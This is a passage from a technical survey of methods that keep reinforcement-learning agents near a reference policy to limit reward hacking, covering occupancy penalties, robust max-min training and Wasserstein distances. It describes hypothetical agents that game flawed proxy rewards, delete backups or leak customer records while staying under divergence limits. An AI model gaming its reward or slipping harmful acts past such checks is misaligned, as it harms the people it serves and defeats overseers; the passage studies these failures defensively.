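A program can't calculate the occupancy of a complicated policy directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between the two occupancies with a second network. They call the algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). Each round has four steps:

1. Run the agent and the reference, and record the states and actions of both.
2. Train the second network, the discriminator, to tell which policy a given state and action came from. With perfect training its output d(s,a) equals $\ln(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0})$.
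3. Estimate the chi-squared divergence as the average of $e^{d}-1$ over the agent's data, and subtract from each proxy reward a penalty proportional to $e^{d}-1$. For a KL penalty, subtract a multiple of d instead.
4. Update the agent with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

Clipping the penalty weakens the protection in practice. The researchers clip it at a fixed size in each environment because the exponential sometimes becomes very large, and their training runs crashed without clipping. The theorem requires an unlimited penalty on behavior the reference never shows, and a large enough flaw in the proxy can outweigh a clipped penalty.

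They compared penalties in five settings, including traffic and glucose. The third is a pandemic simulator in which the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits political costs. The fourth is a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. In the fifth, a chat model is trained against a small reward model and scored by a much larger one. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty weight, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

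| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on states only | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| Chi-squared on states only | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
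| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| (Trained on the true reward) | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

In the glucose simulator, every occupancy penalty beat the reference and neither action penalty did. In the pandemic simulator, the action penalties scored within 0.06 of the reference, which is about the noise between runs. In traffic, by contrast, a chi-squared penalty on states alone barely beat the reference and did much worse than either action penalty. The KL version had a good median, but its standard deviation across runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have collapsed. These results may be due to the traffic rewards including acceleration, since the theorem covers state-only occupancy only if the rewards don't depend on the action.

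The difference between chi-squared and KL is clearest in the chat experiment. Models trained with chi-squared beat the reference at five of the nine weights tested, and those five spanned a factor of 100, while models trained with KL beat it at only two. At the best weights, an automated judge preferred the chi-squared models to the reference 52% to 54% of the time in all five runs, but it preferred the model from one of the five KL runs only 12% of the time.

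These results depend on choosing the weight by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. In traffic, the best weight for chi-squared on states and actions gave a true reward of −1.15, and a quarter of that weight gave −54.35. Too much weight was also harmful. In the glucose simulator, five times the best weight gave −113.3, although in theory a heavier penalty should only bring the agent back to the reference's −72.6. Training evidently didn't optimize the intended objective.

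### What the theorem against action penalties assumes

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on actions can't give the same kind of guarantee. Their theorem covers any correlation r between 0 and 1, any f-divergence between action distributions, and any strictly increasing function, zero at zero, that turns the discounted average of the per-step divergence into a penalty. Once these are fixed, the proof chooses an environment that defeats the penalty, with a discount γ as close to 1 as necessary.

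The environment has two important states, which we can think of as a healthy and a degraded database. The true reward is +1 when the database is healthy and −1 when it is degraded, and the proxy reverses these. Two other states, where the rewards agree, keep the overall correlation at r. The reference lets a healthy database degrade with probability 1 − γ per step and never repairs it. The agent doubles this probability. At γ = 0.999, the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, which gives a KL of 0.00039 nat per step in the healthy state, and the share of time in the degraded state rises from a half to two-thirds. As γ approaches 1, the KL shrinks toward zero but the shift from a half to two-thirds remains, so eventually the proxy gain outweighs the penalty. Each point of proxy reward gained here reduces the true reward by a point, so the policy that maximizes the penalized objective is a hacking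 policy too.

The theorem doesn't show that every weight fails in a given environment. If the designer knows γ, a limit on actions does limit occupancy. To see this, end the episode at random, continuing with probability γ after each step. The episode reaches step t (counting from 0) with probability $\gamma^t$, and ends there with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. The state and action at the last step therefore follow the occupancy measure exactly. By the chain rule, the KL between the two policies' shortened trajectories is the sum of the per-step KLs, each weighted by the chance of reaching that step. By the data-processing inequality, keeping only the last state and action can't increase it:

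$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})\ \le\ \sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\mathrm{KL}_t\big]=\frac{\bar K}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the KL between the two policies' action distributions at step t, and $\bar K$ is its discounted average over the agent's own trajectories. In the degrading database example, $\bar K$ is about 0.00013 nat, the bound is 0.13 nat, and the actual occupancy KL is 0.057 nat.

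The inequality gives little protection on long tasks. With γ = 0.999, an average KL of 0.01 nat per step allows an occupancy KL of up to 10 nats. That is enough for the agent to spend 76% of its time in a state where the reference spends a millionth of its time.

An action penalty can also come with a guarantee. Suppose the highest and lowest values of $\tilde Z - rZ$ differ by at most W. Total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ (Pinsker's inequality), so the spurious proxy gain is at most $W\sqrt{\bar K/(2(1-\gamma))}$. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because this penalty depends on γ, while the theorem fixes the penalty before the environment. But with W = 6 and γ = 0.999, guaranteeing a spurious gain below 0.6, as in the example with r = 0.8, requires an average KL below 0.00002 nat per step. Without a limit on W there is no such guarantee, because a KL limit on occupancy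 fails under heavy-tailed rewards, just as one on trajectories does.

### When the good policy is as far away as the hack

A penalty on occupancy also has trouble if the behavior the designers want is itself far from the reference. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this in four small gridworlds. They compared three policies in each: a reference trained in a version of the game with the exploit removed, a hacking policy trained on the proxy, and a good policy trained on the true reward. Then they checked whether any penalty weight λ makes the good policy score best of the three. Write J for a policy's average proxy reward and D for its distance from the reference, with subscripts G, H and F for the good, hacking and frozen reference policies. When the hacking policy is farther away than the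 good one, λ must satisfy

$$\frac{J_H-J_G}{D_H-D_G}\ <\ \lambda\ <\ \frac{J_G-J_F}{D_G}$$

Suppose the reference policy scores 10, a good policy scores 20 at a distance of 2, and a hacking policy scores 50 at a distance of 5. The good policy beats the hacking policy only if the weight λ is above 10, and it beats the reference only if λ is below 5, so no weight works. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 10, any λ between 3.75 and 5 would work.

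The table shows the share of ten training runs in which at least one weight worked. The researchers turned each trained network into a stochastic policy in two ways. Softmax gives better actions higher probability, and ε-greedy takes the best action except for a 5% chance of a random one.

| Gridworld | Softmax, square root of chi-squared | Softmax, KL | ε-greedy, square root of chi-squared | ε-greedy, KL |
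|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With softmax, the results look very bad in three of the four games, but the results change a lot with the method used to make the policies random, which is unrelated to safety. The test also considers only three fixed policies, whereas a trained agent could settle on a policy in between that still improves on the reference. On the other hand, the test allows a different weight for each run, which is more freedom than a designer would have, so a single weight would do no better.

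I think the test result reflects the choice of reference more than the use of occupancy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato grid, the reference was a policy trained on the true reward with 10% random actions added, so very good behavior was close to it, and training with the chi-squared penalty even beat training on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues used a reference that had learned in a simplified game, and the best policy in the full game could be much farther from that reference.

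Their own method, MCVL, doesn't use a reference policy. When the agent receives a reward that its learned reward model didn't predict, MCVL trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both by what the agent has learned to value so far, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. In these four games and three simulated robot tasks, the results were comparable to training on the true reward. But MCVL needs initial data free of hacking, and it can't stop a hack that the reward model already scores highly.

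### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the assumption that the proxy is r-correlated but train the agent against the worst true reward it allows. Any such reward, once standardized, is $r\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W$, where W has variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy under the reference. The agent's proxy gain g accounts for part of its distance from the reference, and the worst W exploits all the rest. The guaranteed gain is therefore

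$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

in standard deviations of the true reward. With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 1 now guarantees 0.8, compared with 0.5 from the earlier theorem. Both formulas cross zero at the same proxy gain, here 0.6, so they agree about which agents are certain to improve on the reference. The new formula gives the exact worst case, and maximizing it can lead to a different policy.

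The researchers trained agents this way in the same five settings. They also ran ORPO with a more fully trained discriminator, because they suspected that the original one received too few updates. The table gives the true reward, with the glucose values in thousands. The references differ from those in the earlier table, so the numbers can be compared only within this table.

| Setting | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, fuller discriminator | Max-min |
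|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Chat | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 |

ORPO earned the most true reward in three settings but fell below its reference in the pandemic simulator. Max-min had the highest worst-case reward everywhere except in the tomato grid, where ORPO with the fuller discriminator did best on the behavior that the reference had also shown. In traffic, the worst-case reward was −268 for max-min and −19,600 for ORPO. Max-min trains on that measure, so its lead is unsurprising, and the true reward is unlikely to be as perverse as the worst case. The pandemic result is better evidence that the extra caution helps.

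A more worrying finding is that ORPO's agents visited states and actions that the reference never visited, about 0.04% of the time in the traffic environment. In theory, the penalty for this is infinite. Training the discriminator more fully halved this share, and it was zero under max-min.

Nobody knows the correlation r in practice, and max-min is sensitive to it. In the traffic environment, the max-min agent earned less true reward than the reference at seven of the nine values of r tried, from 0.1 to 0.9, while ORPO did so at only two of the corresponding weights. Assuming too high a correlation voids the guarantee, while assuming too low a one should only make the agent cautious. But r = 0.1 gave one of the worst results, so the training must have fallen short of the theory here too. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference's behavior and estimating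 r from that, which seems worth the effort wherever people can judge individual states.

### What occupancy leaves out

An occupancy measure doesn't record which events happened in the same episode, or in what order. Suppose the reference reads confidential records in 10% of episodes and sends email outside the company in another 10%, but never does both. An agent that does both in 10% of episodes and neither in the rest spends the same share of its time on each as the reference does. If the state doesn't record what the agent has read, the two occupancies are identical, although the agent may be leaking the records. The reverse KL over whole trajectories is infinite, because the reference never does both.

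Occupancy KL also dilutes rare acts. Suppose the reference emails the customer list to an outsider once in a million episodes, and the email is one command out of 1,000. An agent that leaks the list in every episode spends only 0.1% of its time on the leak, so its occupancy KL is 0.013 nat, while its trajectory KL is 13.8 nats. The next table gives the highest leak rate possible under a KL limit of 0.1 nat, ignoring the discount and assuming at most one leak per episode.

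| Limit of 0.1 on | Comparing trajectories | Comparing occupancies |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 10% | 100% |
| Reverse KL | 1.2% | 100% |
| Chi-squared | 0.03% | 1% |
| Logarithm of the maximum ratio | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 in a million |

Dilution affects every measure except the maximum ratio, where it shrinks both shares by the same factor. Discounting makes the problem worse for the other measures. With γ = 0.99, which Laidlaw and colleagues used in their simulators, the thousandth step carries less than a millionth of the total weight, so an agent could leak the list at the end of the episode and barely change those measures.

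A designer can repair much of this by adding memory to the state, such as a flag that turns on when the list leaves the company and stays on. The leak then counts for the rest of the episode, though a late leak still counts for little. But the designer has to think of the flag. At the other extreme, the state could be the full history of the episode. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the occupancy KL then equals the discounted sum of per-step KLs in a deterministic environment, so it again counts every harmless difference in wording.

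### Chat models and agents with tools

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, comparing occupancies adds nothing to comparing replies. The prompt has the same distribution under both policies, so its probability cancels from the ratio of the two occupancies, and any f-divergence between them equals the divergence between the policies' reply distributions, averaged over prompts. Treating each token as a separate action doesn't help, because only one sequence of actions leads to each partial text, so the result about full histories applies.

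Tools change this, since many different sequences of commands can leave a database in the same condition. If the state is the condition of the database and its logs, an agent that only words its queries differently is at zero distance from the reference. An agent whose false reports are in the logs half the time, compared with a millionth of the time under the reference, is 6.2 nats away. This measure ignores differences in wording but registers the false reports, a combination the budget on kinds of command failed to provide.

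Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two approaches to diverge once developers train language models over many turns or with tools. Their language-model experiment and the one by Liu and colleagues both used single replies, so neither tests that expectation. The discriminator is likely to be the obstacle, because it would have to compare conditions made up of files, tables and web pages rather than glucose levels. It has trouble even in simulators. In the pandemic and glucose experiments, Liu and colleagues found that it never flagged any behavior as new to the reference, and they suspect it may have missed the rare cases. Chi-squared and KL also treat a glucose level just outside the reference's range the same as one far outside it, whereas a Wasserstein distance between occupancies would distinguish them.

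## Using Wasserstein distances and choosing what counts as near

Suppose a reference policy always keeps a diabetic patient's glucose between 70 and 180 units, with an average of 120. An agent copies it 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time the reading is 181. The reverse KL between their glucose levels is infinite, and it would also be infinite if that reading were 400. A Wasserstein distance based on the difference between readings is 0.61 units for 181 and 2.8 units for 400. Someone has to choose this measure of how near two readings are, called the ground metric, and the choice determines which harms the Wasserstein distance can limit.

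### Moving probability from one policy to the other

The Wasserstein-1 distance treats the two policies' distributions as two arrangements of the same total amount of probability. A plan Γ pairs what the agent does, x, with what the reference does, y, so that x on its own follows P and y on its own follows Q. The distance is the smallest average gap that any plan achieves:

$$W(P,Q)=\min_{\Gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\Gamma}\big[d(x,y)\big]$$

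In the glucose example, the agent's extra 1% has to come from readings that average 120, so it moves 61 units on average, and 1% of 61 is 0.61.

The same number has a second form, the dual, which Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of these methods, credit with much of the distance's popularity in machine learning. Let g be any function that changes no faster than the ground metric, so that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ d(x,y) everywhere. Then

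$$W(P,Q)=\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_P[g]-\mathbb{E}_Q[g]$$

Half of this is easy to prove. Under any plan, the difference between the two averages is the average of g(x) − g(y), which can't exceed the average of d(x,y). The harder half is showing that some g reaches this limit for the best plan.

The dual form of the Wasserstein distance W shows that if a harm C changes by at most L per unit of the ground metric, the agent's average harm exceeds the reference's by at most L·W, and some harm of that kind reaches this bound. The bound holds even if C is unbounded and heavy-tailed. The earlier agent that freed disk space by deleting live tables was only 0.0105 nat from its reference in KL. With gigabytes freed as the ground metric, its Wasserstein distance is 20, equal to the whole rise in its average reward, so a limit of 0.1 on that distance would have stopped it almost at once.

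Harms that jump are harder to limit. Let A be a set of harmful situations and $A_m$ everything within a distance m of it. Probability that the agent puts in A either comes from inside $A_m$, where the reference has only $Q(A_m)$ to give, or travels at least m. So

$$P(A)\ \le\ Q(A_m)+\frac{W(P,Q)}{m}$$

If glucose below 54 is dangerous and the reference never goes below 70, the margin is 16 units, and limiting the Wasserstein distance to 0.1 unit keeps the agent out of danger at least 99.4% of the time. If the reference often sits at 55, the inequality gives only a very weak guarantee.

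If the ground metric puts any two different behaviors at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation, and a limit of 0.1 again allows the database agent to wipe the data in a tenth of its episodes. A designer could put a wipe at distance 1,000 from everything else, which would lower the permitted increase in wipes to one in 10,000 episodes, but this only works for harms the designer has thought of.

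A limit on the Wasserstein distance W between two distributions of trajectories carries over to their outcomes only under a condition. If two outcomes are never more than K times as far apart as the trajectories that led to them, the distance between the outcome distributions is at most K·W, because any plan that pairs trajectories also pairs their outcomes. *Wasserstein Formulation of Reinforcement Learning* (Dus, 2026) makes a similar assumption about single steps, that a unit change in the action changes the next state by at most one fixed amount and a unit change in the current state changes it by at most another. When the second amount is above 1, small differences can grow over an episode.

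### Two throttles

Suppose one controller always sets a throttle to 0.50 and another always sets it to 0.51. The Wasserstein distance between them is 0.01, but the KL divergence is infinite because neither ever takes the other's action. Carey found the same difficulty with quantilizers and exact controllers. If both controllers add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence becomes finite and equals the squared difference between their settings divided by 2σ².

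| Agent's throttle (reference 0.50) | Wasserstein distance | KL without noise | KL with noise of 0.1 | KL with noise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.005 nat per step | 0.5 nat per step |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | infinite | 8 nats per step | 800 nats per step |

KL between two noisy controllers depends on how far apart their settings are, measured in units of the noise width. Researchers usually choose that width to help the agent explore, and a tenfold change in it changes the KL by a factor of 100. With a Wasserstein distance, the designer has to state the unit explicitly.

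### Penalties on actions

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed log of past behavior, without letting it try anything. The agent can't reliably estimate how good an action is if the log doesn't contain it, so designers keep the agent near the policy that produced the log, which serves as the reference. Zhu and colleagues report that a 2019 framework called BRAC let designers penalize distance from the reference using KL, a Wasserstein distance or a third measure, and that having a penalty mattered more than most of the elaborate additions in earlier methods.

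*Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) penalizes an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. It trains two networks that turn random noise into an action. The first learns only to imitate the log and needs about ten small calculations per action. The second needs one calculation, and it learns to maximize estimated value minus a multiple of the squared gap between its action and the first network's action for the same noise. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest average squared gap that any pairing of the two networks' actions can give. Pairing them by their noise may not reach that minimum, so the average gap can overestimate the squared distance but never underestimate it, which is the direction of error a cautious designer would prefer.

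The method was best or close to best on most of 73 tasks with simulated robots. On five tasks in which an ant-shaped robot plays soccer, it scored 60, while ReBRAC, a strong method with simpler policies, scored 0. In the largest maze, ReBRAC scored 26 and the method scored 9. These results give little evidence about the distance itself, because Park and colleagues mainly compared ways of training a policy toward high estimated value. They also had to tune the weight of the penalty for each environment. Their table lists KL as ignoring distances between actions, but they note in a footnote that this may not hold for Gaussian policies, and the throttle numbers are an example.

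Nearness between actions can also mislead in a physical task. The racing driver described earlier passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. If the two sides are at −1 and +1 and the obstacle is at 0, an agent that always steers at the obstacle has a Wasserstein-1 distance of 1 from the driver, and so does an agent that always passes on the left. With squared gaps, the first agent's penalty is 1 and the second's is 2, so the crash counts as the smaller change. Only the value estimate can steer the agent away from the obstacle, and that estimate is a guess because no driver in the log ever drove into it.

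*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na et al., 2026) uses a Wasserstein distance to keep a language model near a frozen reference model. In the paper's example, the models describe a picture of a small cat. If the reference outputs "cat", a model that outputs "kitten" is as far from it in KL as one that outputs "table". The paper's ground metric is the straight-line distance between the reference model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words and pieces of words. The dual form of the Wasserstein distance then gives each token a penalty, which training subtracts from the reward as it would a log-ratio.

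The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model with this penalty and compared it with a model trained with the usual reverse KL penalty. GPT-4 preferred the first model's summaries 60.8% of the time and its dialogue 61.6% of the time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the rate for summaries fell to 53.2%. Each comparison used five samples of 50 prompts. The new penalty had a correlation of 0.917 with KL, but it was usually more lenient once the researchers had put both on a common scale. That leniency may help a model write better summaries, but it isn't a reason to use the penalty as a safety limit.

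### When one word reverses the meaning

The leniency is a problem when the metric puts harmful acts close to harmless ones. Suppose the reference's usual command is "delete the backups of closed accounts". Take the number of changed words as the ground metric, and compare two agents:

- One issues the usual command 95% of the time and "delete the backups of open accounts" the other 5%. Its distance from the reference is 0.05 word.
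- One always issues "erase all backups belonging to closed accounts", which does the same thing as the original. Its distance is 4 words.

The harmless agent is 80 times as far away as the dangerous one. Token embeddings probably wouldn't fix this. Words like "open" and "closed" appear in the same kinds of sentences, so a model that learns from text tends to represent them similarly. By contrast, the reverse KL of the dangerous agent is infinite if the reference never issues the command about open accounts.

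Under a penalty the gap is even wider. With a price of β per unit of Wasserstein distance, the agent can choose the plan as well as its own behavior, so it solves a separate problem for each thing y that the reference might do:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\max_x\big(r(x)-\beta\,d(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

This formula does not include the reference's probability of doing x. If a flaw in the proxy makes deleting the wrong backups worth 10 extra points and β is 1 point per word, the agent always deletes them, whether the reference did so once in a million episodes or never. The usual reverse KL penalty would hold the rate to 2.2% in the first case and to zero in the second. Raising β above 10 would stop the agent from deleting them, but would also block every useful wording change worth less than 10 points a word.

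Zhu and colleagues make the same point about robot arms. If the log contains pushes of 4 and 5 centimeters, a push of 4.5 is near the data and a 1-centimeter pull is far from it. But they warn that a small transport cost "does not certify that an action is safe", and the action may still be one the reference never takes. In another of their examples, the metric can be improved by hand. A two-fingered gripper tolerates an error in a block's position along one direction but drops the block if the error is in the other, so the metric should give more weight to the second kind of error. An engineer can work out such weights from the robot arm's geometry, but nobody has a comparable list for everything a command line can do.

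### Distances between states

A metric on states avoids the wording problem because both phrasings of the harmless command leave the database in the same state. Most work on Wasserstein distances between occupancy measures comes from imitation learning, where the demonstrator is the reference. Early in training, a learner visits states that the demonstrator never visited. A GAIL-style discriminator can then tell the two apart perfectly, so it provides almost no signal for moving toward the demonstrator. A Wasserstein distance still shrinks as the learner's states get closer to the demonstrator's.

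Zhu and colleagues describe several ways to turn the distance into a reward. Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning (2019) trains a network as the function g in the dual form, penalizes it for changing too fast, and rewards the learner according to the network's output. Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (2021) needs no second network. It matches each state and action of the learner to the nearest demonstrated ones that it hasn't already used up, and gives a smaller reward the farther away they are. This greedy matching never underestimates the true distance, but it can overestimate it. A third method, from 2023, gives each step of an unlabeled log a reward based on its distance from its match in a demonstration.

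If the true reward changes by at most L per unit of the ground metric, two policies' average true rewards differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between their occupancy measures. This guarantee doesn't need the proxy to correlate with the true reward, as the guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues does, but it does need a true reward that doesn't change abruptly between points the metric counts as near.

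Like occupancy measures, these methods ignore the order of states. A plan that matches unordered states could pair a demonstration with the same run performed backward, so a 2024 method allows matches only between moments at nearly the same time in each run. The survey also reports evidence that the plan matters less than the metric. Dong, Omori and Ross (2026) found that rewarding closeness to demonstrated states, without a transport plan, could perform as well as the labeling methods on broad benchmarks.

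### Comparing summaries of whole episodes

*Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2019) compares policies by their whole trajectories, because two policies can act alike at each moment and still behave very differently overall. The designer chooses a function that summarizes each trajectory, for example by its final state, total reward or list of actions. The Wasserstein distance then compares the two policies' distributions over these summaries. The functions that solve the dual problem give a trajectory a higher score the more typical its summary is of one policy and the less typical it is of the other, and training adds these scores to the reward.

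KL would be awkward here because many trajectories lead to the same summary. Computing a summary's probability under the policy requires adding up the probabilities of all those trajectories.

For a database, the summary could be the numbers of tables left, backups left and confidential records sent outside the company. Because the summary describes one episode at a time, the distance would catch the leaking agent from the occupancy example, which read records and sent email in the same episodes. It would also ignore the stylist's rewording. But if an agent changes only things the summary omits, the distance will still be zero.

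Pacchiano and colleagues prove one guarantee, for a summary that counts visits to each state. Training methods like TRPO estimate a new policy's reward as if it visited the same states as the old one. If the Wasserstein distance between the two policies' visit counts is at most δ, and no action is better or worse than the old policy's average behavior by more than ε, this estimate exceeds the true reward by at most δε. This holds because the expected visit counts differ by at most δ, summed over all states, and each misplaced visit adds at most ε to the error.

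The experiments are further from testing a safety limit than the theory suggests. The policy-gradient version beat TRPO with a KL limit on all six simulated control tasks, over five runs each. But its summary was only the list of actions, as in TRPO, and its anchor was the previous policy, so this result is about stable training. In a second set of experiments, the researchers used the distance to push an agent away from its previous behavior so that it would explore. A wall blocked a simulated robot's obvious route to its goal. The researchers compared final positions for a simple moving point, and the rewards still to come at each step for a four-legged robot. Only their method reached the goal in both cases, which suggests that the distance can detect differences in where an agent ends up. In a simple imitation example, the distance draws an agent toward an expert, and training needs only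 the expert's summaries.

### Metrics built from consequences

A designer who doesn't want to choose a summary by hand can try to derive the metric from what happens next. A bisimulation metric calls two states close if they give similar rewards now and lead to similar states later, whatever the agent does. Zhu and colleagues give this form:

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big((1-\gamma)\,|R(s,a)-R(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(T(\cdot|s,a),\,T(\cdot|s',a)\big)\Big)$$

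Here R is the reward, T gives the next-state probabilities, and $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance with d itself as the ground metric. The definition is circular, but applying the formula repeatedly, starting from d = 0, converges to a unique answer.

Consider a firm that earns 1 point a day while its live data exist and 0 after it loses them. Every day there is a 0.1% chance of a disk failure. With backups the firm restores everything, and without them the data are gone for good. Nobody makes new backups, the discount γ is 0.999 per day, and the agent's actions make no difference. The distance between having the data and having lost them works out to 1, the maximum. For the distance x between a database with backups and the same database without them, today's rewards are equal, so

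$$x=0.999\,(0.999\,x+0.001\cdot 1)\quad\Rightarrow\quad x\approx 0.5$$

The two databases look almost identical today, but in this metric they are half as far apart as a working database and a lost one. The next table compares each of the two earlier commands with "delete the backups of closed accounts".

| Command the agent always issues | Words changed | Reverse KL if the reference never issues it | Distance by consequences |
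|---|---|---|---|
| "delete the backups of open accounts" | 1 | infinite | 0.5 |
| "erase all backups belonging to closed accounts" | 4 | infinite | 0 |

Under this metric, the best total discounted reward available from two states also differs by at most d/(1 − γ), which is 500 points here. The actual totals are 1,000 with backups and 500 without.

Calculating this metric requires knowing the reward in every state and the effect of every action, including actions considered too risky to try. The reward is the bigger problem. If it is the flawed proxy, the metric misses whatever the proxy misses. For example, if the reward ignores privacy, a database whose customer list has leaked is at distance zero from one whose list is safe, unless the leak later affects something the reward does count. The formula uses only the size of the difference in reward, so the designer doesn't have to know whether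 a change is good or bad. A weighted list of everything that might matter could therefore replace the true reward, but someone would still have to write it.

Another option uses only the dynamics. According to Zhu and colleagues, Rupf and colleagues (2025) measure a mismatch by a learned estimate of how hard it is to get from the agent's state to the demonstrator's. This measure is not symmetric. Wiping a database takes one command, but restoring it without a backup is impossible, so measuring from the agent's state to the demonstrator's puts irreversible acts far away. The measure would miss the leak of a customer list if the state doesn't record it, and the estimate will be poor for situations that are rare in the data.

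### What the distance costs to compute

Training code can calculate KL from the logarithms of the probabilities both policies give each action, but a Wasserstein distance requires a search over transport plans. With N samples from each policy, an exact solver takes on the order of N³ log N operations. Most methods add entropic smoothing, a small bonus for spreading the plan out. They can then find the plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of an N-by-N table until they have the required totals. Na and colleagues kept the extra training time to 2.5% per step by considering only the 128 most likely tokens of each policy and the 512 nearest neighbors of each token.

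The smoothed distance from a policy to itself is generally not zero, so a penalty can keep pushing an agent that already matches the reference. A corrected version subtracts this offset, but Zhu and colleagues note that many methods omit the correction. The amount of smoothing has to suit the scale of the metric, because too much hides the differences the metric is meant to capture and too little makes the calculation slow and unstable. In Na and colleagues' summary test, cutting the number of rescaling rounds from 10 to 5 lowered the win rate against reverse KL from 60.8% to 32.8%. Raising it to 30 should have made the calculation more accurate, but the win rate was 53.6%, so some of the lead at 10 rounds may have been luck or a benefit of the approximation.

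Training a network as the function g avoids the table. But any g that obeys the speed limit gives a value no higher than the true distance, so a poorly trained network makes the agent look closer to the reference than it is. Na and colleagues tried this approach first and found that it constrained the policy too little. Methods that build a pairing, like the shared noise in Flow Q-Learning, can overestimate the distance instead.

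Estimating the distance from samples gets much harder as the number of dimensions grows. As a rule of thumb, with n samples in D ≥ 3 dimensions, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/D}$, because the samples have to fill the space before each point has a near neighbor. With 10 dimensions and 10,000 episodes, two samples from the same policy will appear about 0.4 apart on a scale where typical differences are around 1. Halving that error takes 1,024 times as many episodes. Averaging the distance over many one-dimensional projections needs far fewer samples, but it changes what the distance measures. Because high-dimensional estimates need so many samples, Zhu and colleagues advise against comparing raw observations, and practitioners usually compare a small set of learned or chosen features instead. A three-number summary of a database episode needs far fewer samples than the full logs, but the limit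 then covers only those three numbers.

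## Testing whether closeness in actions gives closeness in outcomes

If both policies act in the same environment, a limit on trajectory KL also limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between them, by the data-processing inequality. A limit on the distance between single actions gives no such guarantee, because an agent can choose almost the same action as the reference at every step and still reach a very different outcome. It can also choose quite different actions and reach the same outcome.

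### How a small error grows

In the glucose example, part of each deviation carried over to the next step. In other systems a deviation grows instead. Consider a machine whose position x changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t$$

where u is the policy's action and a is a fixed property of the machine. The reference always chooses 0. The agent, because of a small error in training, always chooses 0.01. If both start at x = 0, the agent's position after t steps is

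$$0.01\,(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{t-1})=0.01\cdot\frac{a^t-1}{a-1}$$

When a is 0.9, the machine damps each error, and the agent stays within 0.1 of the reference. When a is 1.1, the machine amplifies each error, and the agent is about 1,378 away after 100 steps. The Wasserstein distance between the two policies' actions is 0.01 per step in both machines, using the difference in settings as the ground metric.

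If both policies add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, as the throttle controllers did, the KL over 100 steps is 0.5 nat for any value of a. The table compares the shift in the agent's average position with the standard deviation of the reference's position.

| Steps | Shift when a = 1.1 | Reference's spread when a = 1.1 | Shift when a = 0.9 | Reference's spread when a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
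| 10 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.065 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 11.6 | 25.6 | 0.099 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 1,378 | 3,007 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

After 100 steps, the shift is 0.46 of the reference's spread in the unstable machine and 0.44 in the stable one. In the unstable machine, the probability of any event that depends on the final position rises by at most 18 percentage points. A small KL is appropriate here, because the reference's own noise already throws this machine thousands of units off and the agent adds comparatively little. If the noise were 0.001 instead, the shift would still be 1,378, but it would be 46 times the reference's spread, and the trajectory KL would be 5,000 nats.

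Rare harms can still become several times more likely, as with database wipes. If the machine breaks at any position above 12,000, the reference breaks it in about 3 of every 100,000 runs and the agent in about 21.

### When the demonstrations hide the danger

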